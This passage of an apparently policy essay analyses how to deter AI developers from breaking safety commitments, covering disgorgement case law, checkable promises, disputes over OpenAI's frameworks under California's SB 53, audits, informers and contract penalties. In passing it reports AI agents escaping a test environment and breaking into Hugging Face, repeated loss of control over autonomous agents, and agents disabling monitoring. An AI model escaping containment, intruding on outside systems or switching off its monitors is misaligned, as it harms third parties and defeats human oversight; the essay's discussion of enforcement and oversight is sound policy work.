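The calculation also assumes that the model would have passed the test. If the laboratory had found a dangerous ability and the developer had needed ten more weeks to fix it, compliance would have delayed the release by sixteen weeks. At the same weekly rate, the lost sales would have been worth about $213 million before tax instead of $80 million. If no fix would have worked, all the extra profit from the model counts as gain from the breach. A regulator can reduce this uncertainty by requiring developers to keep a copy of every released model, so the laboratory can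 run the missing test later.

### Why the lead over rivals resists calculation

During the six weeks, the developer also wins business customers who stay with it. Suppose they bring in $200 million a year in profit after that. Only the profit that would otherwise have gone to a rival counts as a gain from the breach, and only for as long as those customers stay. If that share is 10% and the customers stay for one year, this part of the gain is $20 million. If the share is 60% and they stay for four years, it is $480 million before discounting.

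A court would have trouble choosing between these figures. Customers may not know what they would have bought, and most of the four years still lie in the future. The right figure also depends on rivals. A rival about to launch an equally good model might have taken most of the business if the developer had waited. A rival might also respond to the early release by cutting short its own tests, and the lead could then disappear within days.

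The lead can also carry over into the next model. If the early release helps the developer finish the successor two weeks sooner, the breach has produced a second early release, which may lead to a third. The further a court follows this chain, the less evidence it will have for each step.

The best evidence of the gain may be what the developer wrote before the breach. If managers told the board that delaying the release by six weeks would cost $400 million, a regulator has an estimate from people who knew the business well and were not yet arguing about a penalty. But managers may have exaggerated the cost to win approval for the release, and once developers know that regulators read such documents, they may stop writing them.

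### What courts count as profit

A court that orders a company to surrender its profits must follow legal rules as well as economic ones. In the United States, the leading recent decisions concern the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws protecting investors. These decisions bind the SEC but do not limit fines, and courts may well look to them when applying similar remedies elsewhere.

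In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), a married couple ran a fraudulent investment fund, and the lower courts ordered them to give up nearly all the money they had raised. The Supreme Court held that courts must first deduct legitimate expenses. Mann notes in *Justices accept, but cabin, SEC’s right to disgorgement in securities litigation* that the couple had spent some of the money on leases and cancer-treatment equipment, which could have value apart from the fraud. The Court also said that the money should generally go to the victims and that each wrongdoer should generally surrender only its own profits. If a cloud company sells the developer's model and keeps a fifth of the income, for example, an order against the developer would not normally cover that fifth.

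Deducting expenses could make a large difference to an AI developer. The new model's revenue over the six weeks was $480 million, but running it cost $180 million. The developer may also want to deduct training costs. If it spent $1 billion on training and spreads this over 50 weeks of sales, the share for six weeks is $120 million, which equals the extra profit from releasing early. A court should refuse this deduction, because the developer would have paid for the training even if it had waited for the test.

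Under *Liu*, a court can refuse deductions such as payments to the wrongdoers for their own services if the whole business is a fraud. This exception probably would not cover a developer that skips one test but otherwise runs a lawful business. A defendant can also lose deductions by keeping poor records. Bradley's *Three years after Liu v. SEC, disgorgement is still a potent remedy* (2023), a law firm's review of later cases, finds that courts often accept the SEC's figure if the defendant's bookkeeping made the net profit hard to calculate.

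Courts had disagreed about whether the SEC must also show that investors lost money. In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that it does not have to. Ongkaruck Sripetch carried out frauds involving at least 20 companies with very low-priced shares, and the SEC sought more than $4.1 million from him. He argued that without proof of losses there were no victims to receive the money. The Court replied that disgorgement is based on what the wrongdoer gained, so a person can be a victim without losing money.

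This only partly helps with safety breaches that have not yet hurt anyone. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the money must still go to victims, meaning people whose legally protected interests the defendant had violated. That could include an investor whom a developer deceived about its safety tests, but probably not a member of the public who only faced a slightly higher risk of a cyberattack. The Court also left open whether the SEC may keep the money when it cannot practically distribute it. In a separate opinion, Justice Thomas argued that defendants should have a right to a jury in such cases, which would leave jurors to weigh estimates like those above.

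The SEC accepted in *Sripetch* that it can claim only profits that the unlawful conduct caused. When lawful and unlawful activities both contribute to a profit, a court has to divide it, which lawyers call apportionment. Courts did this in two old cases that the U.S. Supreme Court cited to show that victims need not prove a loss. In a 1936 case, the court awarded a landowner a third of the profits from his neighbour's tourist cave because about a third of the cave lay under his land. In a 1946 case, a mining company had permission to carry coal from one area across a landowner's property, but also carried coal from elsewhere. It had to pay $500 for the benefit of the extra traffic and nothing for the permitted traffic.

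### One base model and many products

In the cave and coal cases, the courts could measure something physical. An AI developer usually trains one base model and builds many products on it, and those products share computers and staff. If the developer skipped a test of the base model itself, the breach affects all of them. But if the skipped test concerned only one product, a court has to separate that product's profit from the rest.

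Suppose the skipped test applied only to a coding tool. The tool brings in $16 million a week, a fifth of the developer's $80 million weekly revenue, but uses half of the developer's computing power. Running all the products costs $30 million a week. If an accountant splits this cost in proportion to revenue, the tool's share is $6 million and its profit is $10 million a week. If the accountant splits it in proportion to computing power, the tool's share is $15 million and its profit is $1 million a week. Over six weeks, the profit is $60 million by the first method and $6 million by the second, and both are reasonable ways to divide a shared cost.

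Revenue can be just as hard to divide. Many customers pay one subscription for a chatbot, a coding tool and an image generator, so a developer whose coding tool breached a commitment can claim that they subscribed for the chatbot. The developer may also use the base model for its own research, which brings in no revenue. A regulator could avoid some of these disputes by fixing the method of division in advance and requiring separate accounts for each product. That would stop a developer from choosing the most favourable method after a breach, although the developer could still shift prices and costs between products.

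### Substitutes for a measured gain

Because the full gain is so hard to prove, a law or contract can base the payment on something easier to measure. Four possible substitutes have different weaknesses:

| Basis for the payment | Accuracy | Ease of proof | Room for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | Low, because it ignores what the breach earned | High, from audited accounts | Moderate, by moving sales to related companies |
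| Training cost | Low, because cheap models can earn a lot | Moderate, because costs are often shared | High, by assigning costs to other projects |
| Fixed sum per day | Fairly good for early releases if the sum is up to date | High, if the start and end dates are clear | Moderate, by disputing what counts as a release |
| Change in company value | Potentially good, but other news affects it | Low, especially for private companies | Low if the shares trade publicly, higher if not |

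Turnover, a company's total sales, is an attractive basis for a fine because the figure already exists, but it reflects what a company can afford more than what it gained from a breach. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes fining developers a percentage of annual turnover if they fail to enter their models in a government register. For the developer in the example, with sales of about $4 billion a year, a 2% fine would be $80 million. This is slightly more than the $63.3 million gain, but only by coincidence, since the fine would be the same if the developer had released the model one day early. A company with $400 billion in sales, mostly from advertising, would pay $8 billion for the same breach.

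Training cost is specific to the model in question, but it is a poor measure of the gain from a breach because a developer spends the same amount on training whether it releases the model on time or early. It would also be hard to agree on which failed experiments, salaries and data purchases to include. If the penalty were based on training cost, a developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally profitable model would pay less for the same breach.

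Of the four measures, only a change in company value could directly measure the benefit of a lead over rivals, because investors pay for profits they expect years from now. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion gains 3% in value on the day it releases a model six weeks early. Most of that $3 billion may reflect the quality of the model, which investors would have discovered six weeks later anyway, so the increase doesn't equal the gain from the breach. If investors suspect a breach, the price may also already reflect the expected penalty. Private companies have no daily share price, and their value changes mainly when they negotiate with new investors.

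A fixed sum per day suits early release best, because the gain grows with each day the developer saves. At $2 million a day, releasing six weeks early would cost the developer $84 million. The daily rate should include a margin for underestimates and an allowance for the lead over rivals. It also needs regular review, because the old rate will soon be too low for a developer whose sales triple. The rule must count previews for selected customers as a release, or the developer could start selling before the daily charge begins. A daily sum works less well for a test that the developer never runs, because the count of days has no natural end, but the avoided cost is then usually easy to prove from the laboratory's price.

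## Writing obligations that can be enforced and finding breaches

A regulator that knows what a developer gained still has to show that the developer broke its promise. If the promise was to use "adequate safeguards", the developer and its critics will disagree about what counts as adequate, and a judge with no training in AI will have to decide. Economists call an obligation verifiable if an outsider such as a court can establish whether someone kept it. Engineers at the company may know that a safeguard is poor, but no penalty will follow until somebody can prove it.

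In the earlier example of the $600 million gain, the chance of discovery and the chance of proof were both 50%, which made p 25%. Clearer wording raises the chance of proof, while audits and informers raise the chance of discovery.

### Turning a vague promise into a checkable one

Suppose a developer promises to have adequate safeguards against cyberattacks before it releases powerful models. A drafter could make that promise checkable by settling five things:

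| Element | Vague promise | Checkable promise |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Powerful models" | Any model, preview or update that passes a named set of hacking tests, or that nobody has tested |
| Action | "Adequate safeguards" | An outside laboratory spends 200 hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and the developer fixes every method that works |
| Deadline | "Before release" | At least 14 days before anyone outside the testing team can use the model |
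| Evidence | None | The laboratory's signed report, the test logs and a stored copy of the exact model |
| Judge | The developer | A named independent panel, which rules within ten days while the release waits |

The figures are invented, but each entry removes an excuse. The trigger includes untested models because a developer could otherwise avoid the duty by running no tests. The stored copy lets a second laboratory repeat the work. The panel rules before the release because a year later the developer would already have earned its money. If this wording raised the chance of proof from 50% to 90%, p would rise to 45%.

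Precise rules can also fail, because a developer can meet a numerical limit without serving its purpose. xAI set a clear limit on models that lie more than half the time, but argued that the limit did not cover a coding model. Gallagher notes that a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. One score cannot show that xAI aimed for the limit, but a precise limit gives every developer a reason to do so. Using several tests, and keeping some secret until they are run, makes it harder to aim for a passing score.

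### The February allegation against OpenAI

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The row lists what the company requires once a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity. One requirement is safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use of the model by OpenAI's own staff and systems. This requirement has no further condition. The next column explains why such a model is dangerous, and mentions the risk that it could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

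OpenAI reads that phrase as a condition on the safeguards. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and would make the intended meaning explicit in future versions. It also acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It monitored internal use after the model had acted, and conceded that this would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report its framework describes.

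*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports two further arguments from the Midas Project, the group that made the allegation. The group argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy in the new model, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI replied that the model had gone through its full testing and governance process, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

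The system card contains some evidence against that conclusion. US government testers found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the framework defines long-range autonomy as carrying out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction, and this finding does not establish that the model can do so.

The Midas Project's reading of the text is better, because the requirement itself contains no autonomy condition. OpenAI's reading is still arguable, and a court might hesitate to punish a company for acting on it. OpenAI treated the model as High because it passed the thresholds on three sets of cyber tests, even though the company was not certain that the model had the underlying ability. OpenAI had no such threshold for autonomy. A drafter can avoid this problem by providing that any condition the developer cannot test counts as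 met.

### The September allegations

By September the argument was about a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Published in May 2026, it is the company's official framework under California's SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI set out three tiers of increasing danger for each risk except manipulation.

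The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It had published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said a newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements.

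For cyberattacks, the missing tier may be little more than a missing label, because OpenAI classed Astra as "Critical" under the older framework, which defines Critical in almost the same words that the newer one uses for Tier 3. The omission is more serious for loss of control, since the older framework contains no assessment of it, according to the Midas Project.

Even so, a breach would be hard to prove from the framework alone. OpenAI promised to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It also promised to document the results and publish "details", but not expressly to publish a tier number, so it may have assigned tiers privately. SB 53 helps the critics because it separately requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks. If OpenAI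 had promised to publish a tier for each of the four risks on the day of release, with the evidence for it, anyone could have checked within minutes whether it had done so.

No authority has publicly ruled on the February or the September allegations. In February the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In October it said it was monitoring the industry's compliance more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state's November 2026 lawsuit concerns cybersecurity incidents, claims unfair competition and public nuisance, and has not been decided, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

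### Audits and informers

The Midas Project works mainly from what companies publish. An auditor with access to internal records could ask OpenAI whether it had assigned the tiers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines such audits as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

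Suppose an audit finds 60% of the breaches that would otherwise stay hidden, and an employee reports half of those the auditor misses. With the $600 million gain, the figures become:

| Measures in place | Chance of discovery | Chance of proof and punishment | p | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague promise | 50% | 50% | 25% | $2.4 billion |
| Checkable promise | 50% | 90% | 45% | $1.33 billion |
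| Checkable promise and audit | 80% | 90% | 72% | $833 million |
| Checkable promise, audit and informers | 90% | 90% | 81% | $741 million |

An audit has this effect only if the developer cannot avoid it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it decides a release warrants deeper testing and they are "available and feasible". The newer framework provides only that the company "may" seek outside advice. Terms like these let a developer decline an audit when it has something to hide.

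Employees often know about a skipped test before any auditor does. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it does not pay employees who report. Protection from dismissal may not be enough for someone who expects never to work in the industry again, or who owns shares that would lose value if the breach became public.

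The False Claims Act, a US law from the Civil War, pays informers. It applies when a company knowingly makes a false claim for government money. The company owes three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each claim. A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government takes over the case, or 25% to 30% if it does not.

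Suppose a federal agency buys access to a model on condition that an outside laboratory has tested it. The developer falsely certifies that the test took place, and the court puts the agency's loss at $10 million. The developer owes $30 million plus a fine for each false claim. An employee who reported it could receive between $4.5 million and $9 million, which could well persuade someone to come forward. But the Act triples only the government's loss, while the developer's $600 million gain came from all its customers. If the government bought nothing, the Act does not apply. The Supreme Court also held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the false statement must have mattered to the decision to pay, so the case would be weaker if the agency knew the test was missing and kept paying.

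Legislators could extend the informer's share to fines under AI safety laws. The payment would have to depend on a proven breach, because large rewards also attract weak accusations, and innocent developers would bear the cost of answering them. Informers would receive little if the fine were small.

### Paying the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to overlook breaches. Governments could pay auditors instead, but how they pay matters a lot. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied this in *Both Eyes Open*, using a mathematical model in which companies and private regulators gradually adopt whatever strategies earn the most. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed the idea of private regulators, in which the government sets the results it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them.

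Bova and co-authors compare two ways of paying these bodies. A bounty pays the regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays the regulator every time, unless the government finds that it missed unsafe conduct it should have caught. Bounties fail once companies learn to adjust their behaviour to the regulator. Companies behave safely under a thorough regulator, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. A careless regulator earns more, because companies take risks under it and it collects bounties on the few it catches.

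To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose thorough inspection costs a regulator $2 million more than careless inspection, and careless inspectors catch 30% of unsafe companies. With a $10 million bounty, the thorough regulator loses $2 million, while the careless one earns $3 million on average. Suppose instead that the government pays the regulator $10 million unless it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company, and that it discovers half of these misses. The thorough regulator then keeps $8 million. The careless one misses 70% of unsafe companies and loses its fee for half of those, or 35% of the time, so it earns $6.5 million on average.

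In this example, the advantage disappears if the government discovers fewer than about 29% of the breaches that auditors miss. Someone therefore has to check the auditors' work, perhaps by repeating a random sample of their audits. The model also leaves out auditors' concern for their reputations, and it assumes companies can tell how thorough an auditor will be, which they cannot always do. It is still a good reason not to pay auditors solely by the number of breaches they find.

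### Rewards for confessing

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses the kind of lower penalty for confession used in the $600 million example. It shows that deterrence does not suffer if offenders who confess pay the penalty they would otherwise expect on average, because breaking the law still costs them just as much. The authority saves the cost of investigating those who confess. Offenders who dislike risk are also better off, because they exchange a small chance of a ruinous penalty for a fixed payment.

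Early confession also benefits AI safety, because the developer can withdraw a dangerous model before it does harm. But the discount must not be too generous. If the developer could settle for $300 million after gaining $600 million, it could plan the breach and the confession together and keep half the money.

A discount can also be too small to make companies confess. Under the False Claims Act, a court may reduce triple damages to double if a company reports its violation within 30 days of learning of it and before any case begins, and cooperates fully. Leaving aside the per-claim fines, a company that keeps quiet expects to pay three times the loss multiplied by its chance of being punished, so confessing is cheaper only if that chance is above two-thirds. Few companies would confess at a 25% chance, but many more might if they thought an employee was about to report them for a reward.

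A developer's disclosures can also be used against it in court. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint cites OpenAI's reports to the attorney general that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents had been able to disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An authority should be free to use such admissions, but developers will make fewer of them unless the law gives them something in return, such as a penalty discount fixed in advance.

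### Why penalties can lead to weaker promises

Every measure described so far makes a clear promise riskier for the company that wrote it. Suppose a promise to wait for outside tests would bring a developer $20 million in goodwill, but the developer sees a 10% chance that waiting will one day cost it $600 million. If nobody enforces the promise, the developer can collect the goodwill and break the promise if waiting becomes too expensive. If a penalty would force it to wait, the promise has an expected cost of $60 million, which is more than the goodwill is worth, so the developer will not make it.

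Part of this effect is welcome, because a promise that the developer would have broken under pressure gave the public false confidence, and losing it may do little harm. But the developer can also keep the goodwill by promising something that sounds similar but binds it to almost nothing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

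OpenAI's two frameworks set different obligations for nearly the same level of cybersecurity risk. If a model reaches the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law, defines Tier 3 almost identically but does not require a halt. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and rules out deployment if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which OpenAI itself determines. Anthropic similarly left its more detailed policy out of its legal framework.

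Penalties may not explain all of this. OpenAI says that the two documents define catastrophic risk differently, and that its older framework is meant to go beyond the law and advance the science. Methods for measuring manipulation and loss of control are also immature, so some caution in the wording is honest. Vagueness also predates SB 53. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which criticizes the 2025 version, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the framework's safeguards against misuse. Still, a company's lawyers have a strong reason to choose "appropriate" over a number when only the number can lead to a fine.

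Audits do not solve this problem. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its legal framework, because the framework is easy to satisfy.

### Stopping the retreat

The most direct remedy is for the law to set minimum content for frameworks. SB 53 already lists subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and applies safeguards, but a company can cover them vaguely. A stronger law would require every danger level to have a measurable trigger and at least one specific action, and would let the regulator reject a framework that lacked them. OpenAI's Tier 3 would not meet this requirement because OpenAI's framework attaches no particular safeguard to it.

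Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules may be a strength, since the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that politicians should not write the technical rules, but thinks the companies should not write them either. Her model is American accounting, where an expert non-profit body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Such a body could update tests every few months. But it would need experts from the companies it governs, and they might persuade it to set a low standard.

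A common minimum also reduces the competitive disadvantage of safety measures, because rivals have to meet it too. That may be one reason for companies to support it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. To avoid discouraging promises above the minimum, legislators could reserve the largest penalties for breaches of the minimum and punish companies for breaking extra promises mainly when they concealed the breach.

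Another remedy is to require notice before a company weakens its rules. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public may learn of the change after it has taken effect. Requiring 60 days' notice beforehand would give customers and regulators time to object. The requirement would also have to cover reinterpretations of existing rules. OpenAI published its narrower reading of the misalignment rule in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, on the day of the release, and called it a clarification. Improvements and urgent repairs should take effect at once, so someone independent of the company has to decide which changes weaken the rules.

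Requiring a company to give notice before it loosens a commitment only delays the change. A stricter rule would forbid loosening a commitment once its trigger has been met, but events in summer 2026 show that the rule's effect would depend heavily on who decides when that has happened. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Johnston and Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the definition of Critical in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra, then unreleased, might meet that definition. By then the company was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls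 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A ban that began only when OpenAI confirmed the Critical level would have left it free to rewrite the framework during those weeks.

Revising a safety framework at that stage does not necessarily weaken it. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned training run of this kind while it strengthened its safeguards, and it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. The old rule required a halt until the company had specified suitable safeguards, so it had to write new provisions before it could lift the halt. A ban on revisions should therefore allow additions and forbid only reductions.

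An obligation should also start on a date that nobody can dispute. Each model could remain subject to the rules in force when its main training run began, unless later rules are stricter. That would stop a developer from lowering the standard a model must meet after learning what the model can do. An independent panel could approve an exception if an old rule turned out to be harmful.

Even this would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, except for models already in training. The company revised its policy before it reached the levels that required the hardest safeguards. Only a legal minimum can stop a developer from abandoning a commitment that early. Without a legal minimum, a ban on later changes gives companies another reason to promise very little at the start.

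## Contract clauses that fix the price of breach in advance

A developer can rewrite its own safety policy at any time, but it needs the other party's agreement to change a contract. The contract can also state what the developer will pay for a breach, so nobody has to work out afterwards how much it gained from the breach. Neither feature helps much unless the other party wants the developer to keep its promise.

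### Who could hold the contract

Most of the people whom a safety promise protects have no dealings with the developer. If criminals use a model to shut down a power grid, the victims may never have heard of the company that built it. A contract can name outsiders as beneficiaries and let them sue, but a developer has little reason to offer that right to the whole public. American courts are also reluctant to let individuals claim damages under a contract that a government signed for the public's benefit. Someone else therefore has to hold the contract:

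| Holder | What it could withhold | Why it might overlook a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Government buyer | Payment, renewal and future orders | Its staff need the model and may be glad to get it early |
| Cloud or chip supplier | Computing power | It sells more when the developer grows |
| Investor | The next instalment of funding | Its shares gain value when the developer profits |
| Insurer | Cover, or a lower premium | It has no stake in harm that its policy does not cover |
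| Rival developer | Its own compliance with the same promise | It may want to be released from that promise too |
| Trust created for the purpose | Only money or rights that someone gives it | Its trustees may run out of money or interest |

Cloud suppliers have the most leverage, because a developer without computers can't train or run a model. They also have strong reasons not to use it. Amazon and Google, for example, both sell computing power to Anthropic and have invested in the company. If a supplier owned 15% of a developer, its share of a $600 million gain from breach would be $90 million. It would also lose sales by cutting the developer off.

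Insurers are more promising, since they pay for some of the harm and do not share the profit. But an insurer that has sold $500 million of cover loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $500 million or $50 billion. Insurers can also exclude the risk altogether. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) refers to insurance exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and an insurer with such an exclusion has little reason to check whether a developer ran its tests.

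A trust could represent people who cannot sue for themselves. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a similar arrangement for a company that wants to make a believable promise to an AI system with no legal rights. The company signs separate contracts with several people who can sue, and each of them promises to spend any money they receive as the AI asks. Trustees for the public could likewise hold separate contracts with a developer and spend any award on public safety. If each of four trustees independently had a 40% chance of not suing over a breach, the chance that none of them would sue would be less than 3%.

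In practice, trustees might not be very independent, particularly if the developer chose them. According to one comment on the proposal, most of its credibility would come from the character of the people involved, not from the legal mechanism. A developer also needs a reason to sign, which a government could provide by requiring the contract for something the developer wants, such as a permit or a large order.

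### Why a larger agreed sum may change nothing

Suppose the hospitals in the earlier example have a contract under which the developer owes them $800 million if it releases a version before an outside laboratory has tested it. The developer would gain $600 million by releasing early, so the breach would be unprofitable if it had to pay the full $800 million. But an untested version would cost the hospitals only about $3 million, the price of commissioning the test themselves.

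The developer can therefore offer to buy the hospitals' consent. Any payment between $3 million and $600 million leaves both sides better off. If they settle on $200 million, the developer releases the model early and keeps $400 million, while the public bears the risk. Raising the contract's damages for breach to $5 billion wouldn't prevent such a deal, because the hospitals would still lose only $3 million by consenting.

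The argument for efficient breach would support letting a developer pay the other party for consent to break a safety commitment only if the two parties themselves bore the losses. When other people bear them, an agreed sum for breach protects the public only if the party owed that sum can't sell its consent.

The two parties to a contract can agree to delete any clause they wrote, including one that forbids changes, so someone outside the bargain has to be able to object. The contract could require a public authority to approve any waiver, or give a named outsider enforceable rights. Under American law, the original parties generally lose the power to remove an outsider's rights once the outsider has relied on the promise. Trustees could also have a legal duty to refuse offers to renegotiate, and a court could remove trustees who broke that duty.

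### Agreed damages and the penalty rule

Liquidated damages are a sum, fixed in the contract, that a party owes if it breaches. These clauses are common in construction, where a builder might owe $10,000 for each day that a bridge opens late. But courts in the United States, England and Australia will not enforce a sum that they regard as a penalty. The injured party could then claim only the loss it can prove.

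The usual statement of the American rule is section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. The sum set in the contract must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss, and the developer's gain from the breach is not part of the test.

A court could still enforce a clause set at the developer's gain if that gain is an avoided cost. The developer saves $3 million by skipping the test, and the hospitals would spend about $3 million to have a laboratory run it, so a $3 million payment both removes the gain and compensates the hospitals. If the chance of punishment is only 25%, however, the payment must be $12 million for the developer to break even. The hospitals could argue that they would lose $3 million each time and collect only one time in four, but a court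 would probably compare the $12 million with the loss from the single breach before it. A court would almost certainly refuse to enforce a clause set at the $600 million gain from early release.

Even the $3 million clause may be unenforceable. Under the official comment on section 356, a substantial agreed sum cannot be enforced if the breach clearly caused no loss, and a developer could argue this whenever an untested model turned out to be harmless. California's rule is more favorable to the hospitals. For most commercial contracts, courts there ask whether the sum was reasonable when the parties signed, and the party challenging the clause has to show that it was not.

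English courts allow larger sums. In *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015), a businessman had sold control of an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. Under the contract, he would lose the remaining instalments of the price if he broke that promise. He broke it, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the clause. It held that a sum is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest the other side has in performance. In the same judgment, the Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed the free period in a car park. The operator had lost nothing by this, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other shoppers.

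The £85 charge is a useful precedent for safety promises because it shows that an agreed sum can lawfully deter conduct that causes no measurable loss. Ordinary damages may not satisfy a hospital's interest in protecting patients, so an English court might well enforce the $12 million clause. The $600 million clause would probably still fail, because it is far out of proportion to the interest of a few hospitals and English courts don't accept a wish to punish as a legitimate interest. A national health service buying for the whole population would have a better case for enforcing it.

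The High Court of Australia took a similar approach in *Paciocco v ANZ* (2016). A bank had charged credit card customers up to A$35 for late payment, although late payment directly cost it no more than a few dollars. The majority upheld the fees because late payment also affected the bank's wider financial interests, including the money it had to set aside against bad debts. An Australian hospital could therefore point to more than its immediate loss, but it would have to connect the sum to its own interests and could not rely on the developer's profit alone.

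It is uncertain how far an agreed payment can exceed the loss before a court refuses to enforce it. Bauer infers from a line of English cases that courts there have accepted payments of about four times the loss. A payment that large would be enough to cancel out the gain from a breach with a 25% chance of being punished if the gain equalled the loss, which it rarely does. The figure is an input to a theoretical model rather than the result of a survey of judgments, and Bauer runs a compliance firm.

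Bauer also describes a possible trap for contracts in which a provider promises that humans can really override its AI. Courts may decline to protect the interest in human override until they see customers paying for it, but customers won't pay for a promise that courts don't enforce. Bauer knows of no court that has yet recognised the interest. A contract to test a model before release could run into the same problem, although hospitals and governments can at least point to people they have a duty to protect.

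The choice of governing law may help. German courts generally cannot reduce a penalty that a merchant has promised in the course of business, whereas Austrian judges can. A buyer could ask for German law but might then have to persuade an American court to apply a foreign rule that conflicts with the court's own law.

### Should courts enforce penalties?

Charles Goetz and Robert Scott (1977) argued in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle* that courts should enforce agreed sums, however large, unless one side bargained unfairly. A buyer may value performance far more than the market does, and courts have no good way to measure this. In their example, a devoted basketball fan hires a bus to get to a game, and ordinary damages for breach would cover little more than the fare. Because the bus company can control whether the bus arrives, it may be able to insure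 the fan against missing the game more cheaply than anyone else could, and it can sell that insurance by agreeing to a large payment. A company can also show that it is dependable by offering a high sum, because an undependable company would have to pay too often.

This argument fits safety promises well because the value of a test is hard to prove, the developer controls whether the test happens, and outsiders can't easily tell careful developers from careless ones.

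Kenneth Clarkson, Roger Miller and Timothy Muris (1978) replied that a party who would earn more from the other side's breach than from its performance may try to cause the breach. An agency that stood to collect $600 million might be slow to give the laboratory the access it needs. The contract can reduce this danger by paying the money to someone with no influence over the test.

Samuel Rea (1984) doubted that sensible parties would want clauses that set damages above the buyer's loss. The buyer pays for a large agreed sum through a higher price, and an award above its loss is more like a lottery prize than insurance, so a very large sum may be a sign of a mistake. This suspicion is reasonable when a breach can hurt only the buyer, but it is weaker for a safety promise, where the sum is meant to deter a breach that would endanger other people. The case for enforcing large sums is stronger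 when strangers bear much of the harm, but only if the developer cannot pay the buyer to consent to the breach.

### Paying for compliance instead of charging for breach

A contract can avoid much of the penalty rule by making part of the developer's payment conditional on compliance. Instead of paying $200 million and claiming $80 million back after a breach, a buyer can agree to pay $120 million for the model and another $80 million once it receives the laboratory's report. The sums are the same, but in the second version a developer that breaches has no debt to dispute, because it has not earned the $80 million.

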